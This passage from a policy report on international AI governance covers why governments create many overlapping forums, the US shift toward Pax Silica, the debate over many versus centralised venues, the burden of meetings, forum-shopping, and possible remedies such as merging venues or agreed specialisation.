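Only one of the fourteen venues can bind a state, and none built a new secretariat, so a government risks very little by founding one. The pattern extends beyond AI and predates ChatGPT. *New Multilateralism* (2021) describes a "dramatic proliferation" of informal groupings across world politics.

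The Bletchley summit shows what attracted governments to founding new venues. Days before it opened, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) warned that the summit would not deliver an international regulatory framework. The British government was not trying to write one. Sunak said the same day that Britain's answer to AI risk was "not to rush to regulate", and predicted that leadership in safe AI would bring jobs and investment. Four months earlier, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he had told technology businesses that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

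The evidence that governments founded venues for prestige is a host's own words. That they also did so because it required little of them is an inference from how they designed the venues, since a prime minister is unlikely to say publicly that a summit is undemanding.

Founding a venue required neither a treaty nor a large budget, so each government could respond to the same public alarm with its own meeting. If it had required both, governments would probably have had to pool their efforts. This helps explain why they founded separate venues, which the shock alone does not, but a government still needed some other reason to want one.

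The Council of Europe's convention is the clearest exception, since its drafters spent years on a text that creates legal duties. WAICO could become another. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that founding a rival institution shows resolve because it is costly. A substantial budget from China and its partners would make rivalry look like a more likely motive for founding WAICO. If it remains a headquarters with little to spend, low cost and prestige will better explain why it was founded.

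### Why do venues seldom close?

The features that make a venue easy to found also make it easy to keep. Closing one saves little money and may offend its host or the members that find it useful. A government that has lost interest can send a junior official, or nobody, rather than persuade the others to close the venue.

An institution can survive even after its most powerful members move an issue to another venue. In the 1980s rich countries wanted stronger patent protection but could not get it from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each country has one vote. They moved the subject into trade negotiations, which produced the TRIPS agreement of 1994. WIPO lost authority but took on the job of helping its members comply with TRIPS. It later regained some of its role in negotiating treaties when world trade talks stalled, as Morse and Keohane describe.

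GPAI's members kept its name even when they merged it with the OECD's work. The AI summits could end more easily, since they stop if nobody offers to host the next one.

### How the United States changed forums

In 2024 the United States led a General Assembly resolution on AI, supported another led by China, and hosted the first meeting of the network of AI safety institutes. American diplomacy on AI changed in the year after President Donald Trump took office in January 2025.

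According to Basu, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says little about diplomacy beyond the aim of countering "Chinese influence in international governance bodies". Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) also identifies opposition to Chinese influence as a recurring theme. At the start of 2026 the United States left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills. In February it voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI.

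The administration was also founding its own groups in the same period. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Pax Silica is not among the fourteen venues because it deals mainly with supply chains. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and Chile, joined at a Washington summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, Tanner and colleagues report. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement at the summit in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

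In July the State Department invited applications for three Pax Silica projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The work starts with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs service to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals.

Pax Silica is aimed at a rival country rather than at the rules of an existing institution on AI supply chains, so it is not competitive regime creation in Morse and Keohane's sense.

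The administration was still willing to cooperate internationally, but it wanted different things from cooperation, above all customers and secure supplies. At the New Delhi summit, days after the UN vote, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", meaning everything from chips to software. The United States endorsed that summit's undemanding declaration and stayed in the institutes' network.

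The earlier commitments did little to prevent the change. The 2024 resolution and the network's mission statement were not binding, so a new president could change course without breaking a treaty or asking Congress.

The change of president is only part of the explanation, however. In August 2025, seven months into Trump's term, the United States let the resolution creating the UN panel and Dialogue pass without asking for a vote. American officials have explained their objections to the two bodies, but not why they waited until February 2026 to force a vote. Any link between that vote and the launch of Pax Silica two months earlier is inferred from the dates.

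A new government does not always abandon the forums it inherits. Britain's Labour government, elected in July 2024, refused to sign the Paris summit statement, but it now coordinates the international network of AI safety institutes, which grew out of the summits its Conservative predecessor started.

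## Does having many venues help or hinder?

Kerry and colleagues published a full defence of having many venues in February 2025, on the day the Paris summit opened. They called attempts to consolidate international AI governance premature and wanted governments to expand the existing range of forums. Their opponents mainly disagree with them about how much governments should coordinate the venues they already have, and few want a single world authority. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, for example, proposed a small office to act as the "glue" between initiatives.

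### The case for many venues

Kerry and colleagues first argue that AI models change within months, and that small groups of similar governments can respond before a large body has agreed on an agenda. The G7 did begin its Hiroshima Process within six months of ChatGPT's release, and it finished its code five months later. But it didn't open a scheme for reporting on the code until February 2025, about 21 months after the process began. The UN took about as long to get from the Global Digital Compact's promise of a scientific panel to the panel's first report.

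Separate venues can also try different methods at the same time, which Kerry and colleagues describe as "natural experiments". The Hiroshima questionnaire, the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul and the institutes' joint tests are three ways to learn how developers handle risk. However, no venue has the job of comparing these three, and little can be learned from them as experiments unless someone compares the results.

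A third argument is that a network survives the failure of one part. Kerry and colleagues compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if a connection breaks. But internet routes all carry the same kind of traffic, whereas AI venues have different members and tasks, so one cannot automatically take over from another.

Finally, venues can build on one another's work. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary promises from leading developers. The G7 based its code on these promises, and the OECD then designed the reporting scheme. This was a success, but the governments involved were friendly and the OECD already worked for most of them, so it provides little evidence about whether the G7 could work this way with the UN or WAICO.

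In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) calls this kind of optimism "very glass-half full". Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN advisory body, objects that writers on AI governance keep discussing what "we" should do, although states and technology companies hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use it for a common purpose. The objection also counts against a central authority. Chesterman writes that there was neither the appetite nor the money for an ambitious new structure at the UN's 2024 summit.

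### The case for fewer venues, or better-ordered ones

The UN advisory body based its complaint about representation on the 118 countries that were in none of the seven initiatives it examined. But these countries were left out because the initiatives restricted who could join, and a single initiative with similar restrictions would have left them out too. Two venues added later, the UN's Global Dialogue and WAICO, let many of them take part.

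The advisory body warned that the world could split into "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes". The Global Network Initiative reported that the UN scientific panel and speakers in Geneva were also worried about fragmentation. They meant differences between regions' approaches to governing AI. This is a separate problem from the number of international meetings, and closing a summit series would not bring European and American AI law closer together. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide, far more than the number of international venues.

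The complaint about implementation is that nobody follows up on the promises governments and companies make, and the summits' neglect of the Seoul commitments is a good example. A permanent central body could at least keep a better record of promises than a new host every year, but it could not make governments want to enforce them.

Critics also object that small delegations cannot cover so many meetings, and that powerful states or companies can choose the forum with the weakest requirements.

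### What researchers expected in 2020

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares one central body with many, using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. Large negotiations, for instance, have often been slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 per cent cut.

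Separate institutions had also worked against each other. The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged replacing other chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments later had to amend the treaty to correct this.

Most of their expectations about AI can now be compared with events.

| Issue | Expectation in 2020 | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Separate bodies may adopt contradictory rules | No obvious contradiction; most AI texts are too general to conflict |
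| Cost | Many venues strain small delegations and civil society | Supported by the overlapping meetings of July 2026 |
| Speed | Central institutions take years to create | Wrong for the UN panel, which has no powers; right so far for the Council of Europe's treaty, which is not in force |
| Breadth or depth | Wide membership means weak commitments | Supported: 90 countries endorsed the undemanding New Delhi text, but only the EU has ratified the treaty |
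| Forum-shopping | It may speed up rules or weaken them | Two cases in which it kept a proposal alive; no clear case of weakening |
| Coordination | Venues may organise themselves or collide | Some self-organisation around the OECD; little between the clubs and the UN |

Cihon and colleagues feared that a central body would be easier for lobbyists to capture, slow to adapt, and so prominent that its failure would discredit later attempts. They thought a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. Governments have not created a central AI body, so these concerns remain untested.

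### What continued despite American opposition?

The United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025 and voted against appointing the UN panel's members a year later. The venues continued anyway, which suggests that they did not depend on steady American support.

The main venues (the summits, the institutes' network, the Hiroshima reporting scheme and the UN panel) all continued, and American officials still took part in the New Delhi summit and the Global Dialogue.

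Kerry and colleagues were therefore right that trouble in one venue need not spread to the rest. There is less evidence for their claim about redundancy, which requires one venue to take over work that another has dropped. Ministers had promised in Seoul to work on risk thresholds, one of the hardest tasks. France dropped that work, and although every venue survived, no other international venue visibly picked it up. France made that choice before the United States refused to sign, so American opposition was not the immediate cause.

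Voting rules also help explain what survived, since the United States has no veto in the General Assembly. A single universal body that decided by majority might have been just as resilient if it did not rely on American money.

### The cost of two months of meetings

The summer of 2026 was unusually crowded with meetings. The table uses dates from Tanner and colleagues. A delegate-day is one official's time for one day. The last column assumes that a ministry sends two officials to the whole of each meeting, that each official spends a day travelling each way, and that no official attends more than one meeting.

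| Meeting | Place | Dates in 2026 | Length in days | Delegate-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit | Évian | 15–17 June | 3 | 10 |
| Pax Silica summit | Washington | 25–26 June | 2 | 8 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Geneva | 6–7 July | 2 | 8 |
| WSIS Forum | Geneva | 6–10 July | 5 | 14 |
| AI for Good summit | Geneva | 7–10 July | 4 | 12 |
| World AI Conference and high-level governance meeting | Shanghai | 17–20 July | 4 | 12 |
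| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) digital and AI meetings | Shanghai | 23–25 July | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | | | **23** | **74** |

The network of AI safety institutes also met in Seoul in July, and the AI for Good Global Commission held its first meeting during the AI for Good summit. These brought the total to at least nine meetings in two months.

A government with no place at the G7, Pax Silica or APEC could still have attended the other four meetings in the table. Attending all four would have taken 46 delegate-days, slightly more than two officials work in a month. Two officials could not have covered them all, because the three Geneva meetings were all in session on 7 July and full coverage required six people. Sending the same two officials to Geneva for the week and then to Shanghai would have taken 26 delegate-days. Each official would usually have been alone at a meeting,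 and the ministry would have had nobody at one of the meetings on 7 July.

These figures are rough. The G7 summit and the WSIS Forum cover much besides AI, and diplomats already posted to Geneva do not need to travel there. But the estimate leaves out preparation, reporting and the six months of consultations before the Dialogue. The burden is trivial for a large foreign ministry, but one with two AI specialists has to choose which discussions to miss, and the choice is harder if it cannot tell in advance which meeting will matter.

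Meeting in the same city saves a good deal of travel. Combining the three Geneva events into one five-day programme would save more, reducing the time two officials need from 34 delegate-days to 14.

### Has anyone gone forum-shopping?

Forum-shopping means choosing, switching or creating venues to get a better result. It has already happened in AI governance. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI. Cihon and colleagues describe how the United States blocked it in the G7 the following year and the panel's supporters moved the negotiations to the OECD. The proposal became the Global Partnership on AI.

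Talks on autonomous weapons are a second case. In 2020, campaigners frustrated by the slow consensus talks under the UN weapons convention were threatening to move to a separate forum, as the campaign that won a landmine ban had done. Supporters of new rules have since also taken the issue to the General Assembly. In both cases, a second forum let governments keep pursuing an idea after others had obstructed it.

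Critics of having many venues fear that a government or company will use a weak forum to escape a strict one. The United States opposed the UN panel in February 2026 and endorsed the voluntary New Delhi text days later. This resembles such an escape only on the surface, because the panel cannot impose rules that the United States would need to avoid.

The evidence about companies is no clearer. Meta and xAI signed the Seoul commitments, under which each company sets its own risk thresholds, but have never filed a Hiroshima report. They may prefer the looser scheme, though a poor Hiroshima report would have no consequences for them. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues noted that leading companies had joined the OECD's expert group while apparently giving less priority to UN meetings. Executives from several leading companies have since joined the ITU's AI for Good commission, so these companies are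 now engaging with the UN, but the commission does not write rules for them.

Harmful forum-shopping is so far more a risk than a documented problem. It would become more likely if one venue gained binding powers, because companies and governments could then benefit from going elsewhere.

### Which tasks do two venues share, and which does nobody do?

According to a summary by Guey and colleagues, a study by Geith and colleagues of more than a hundred institutions found them "only weakly differentiated by function", meaning that many do similar things.

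Global discussion of AI is one example of overlap. The ITU held an AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva on 10 July 2025, a year before the UN's Global Dialogue first met there. It was the second in an annual series, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reported participants from around 170 countries. The UN event has a General Assembly mandate and a duty to look for common understandings, but worldwide discussion of AI was already under way. The ITU offered the summary of its own dialogue as material for the new one, which at least reduced the duplicated effort.

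Training and other help for poorer countries is more scattered. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, an observer's account from the G20 Interfaith Forum, reports that UN bodies had 508 AI tools in use, many of them hard to find, and still duplicated one another's work. The UN announced a shared AI Resource Hub in response. Some duplication is useful because the need for help far exceeds the supply. Running two training programmes in different countries does no harm, but two agencies waste money if they offer the same course to one ministry. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel also overlap in reviewing the science.

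Several harder tasks have no owner:

- No international body checks whether companies' Hiroshima reports are true or compares the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.
- Governments have not agreed on the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to develop or release.
- Nobody can inspect an advanced model on behalf of the international community, or order its developer to stop.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a treaty that would require close oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes would audit these models and could pause development, neither of which the present network has the authority to do.

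Cihon and colleagues suggested watching whether separate institutions fill gaps without anyone directing them. AI venues have filled gaps that required expertise and goodwill, as in the institutes' joint tests, but not those that require power over companies. Governments would have to grant that power whether there were fourteen venues or one, so reducing the number would not by itself fill the remaining gaps.

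### What would the remedies require?

Merging venues would save the most time and money. The Global Partnership's merger with the OECD's AI work was comparatively easy because the two already shared staff and principles. The three Geneva events are the next most plausible candidates because they all belong to the UN system, though the agencies and governments behind them would have to give up separate programmes. Merging the G7's process with WAICO would be harder, because the G7 countries would have to share control of their code with China and Russia, and China would have to accept language on democratic values that it has avoided in its own proposals.

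A UN coordinating role would leave the other venues in place. Camelli and de Mooij proposed that the Global Dialogue gather scattered efforts into one roadmap with six annexes, on subjects such as testing frontier models and access to computing power. One annex would compare a council, a mechanism linking UN agencies, and an observatory as ways to coordinate institutions. Camelli and de Mooij argue that action on climate change, migration and health advanced only after governments brought scattered initiatives into a single framework. The first Dialogue, however, produced a co-chairs' summary but no roadmap.

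Opinions differ on how much a forum without powers can coordinate. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) compares the Dialogue favourably to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting that can influence the agenda but cannot make binding decisions. Cihon and colleagues had cited the Forum as an example of a weak body because it has no mandate even to consolidate principles.

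Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) takes a position between these two. It argues that the Dialogue's session for comparing initiatives, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", cannot constrain the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO, but could help other countries make their rules compatible. A developer in a poorer country would then not have to pay for the same certification several times. Making rules compatible in this way would require little of the United States and China beyond not obstructing it. Full coordination would require the United States to accept a UN role that it has called overreach, and China to let the UN influence WAICO's work.

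The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025), whose contributors mostly work for Chinese companies and institutes, goes much further. It criticises rules written by "small cliques" and proposes a UN-centred system, built in two stages. UN agencies would first align their work through a common coordination mechanism. The General Assembly could later authorise a platform to set standards and oversee their implementation, while international conventions gradually created duties for states. The plan also includes public reviews of whether countries keep their commitments, arbitration of disputes, and compulsory risk assessments by companies.

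The UN could begin the first stage with its existing agencies, but the second depends on conventions that the United States would probably refuse to join. China may also hesitate, because the plan calls for companies and research institutes to share information about risks in developing models and allocating computing power, and a government that treats AI as a strategic asset may not want its own developers to do that.

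Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met in July 2026 doubted the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on particular issues. The experts' examples were incidents involving openly available models and the reporting of AI risks in the financial system. Both issues are narrow enough for the two rivals to discuss without settling which institution should lead.

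Agreed specialisation requires the least of governments. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which some instruments become "anchors", which provide a common foundation, and others become "hooks" that build on them. The Hiroshima questionnaire could be the anchor for describing how companies manage risk. The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act could then connect to it, so that a company could use much of the same information for both. Governments could keep different laws as long as they explained how the requirements matched.

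This would help small organisations most, because they find it hardest to reconcile overlapping requirements. It could also lower standards to what everyone already accepts. Participants in the discussion wanted countries to remain free to set stricter requirements, and warned that the label "anchor" would become useless if it were applied to too many texts.

Governments would still have to agree on which texts to use. The participants considered the OECD AI Principles among the closest to a text that all countries could build on. China has already accepted much of their content through the G20, so governments may find it easier to agree on the content than on the institution. Tasks that no venue has taken on are harder to assign. A government gives up little by letting another venue lead on definitions, but letting one inspect its companies' most advanced models would mean giving up control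 that neither the United States nor China has offered to share.
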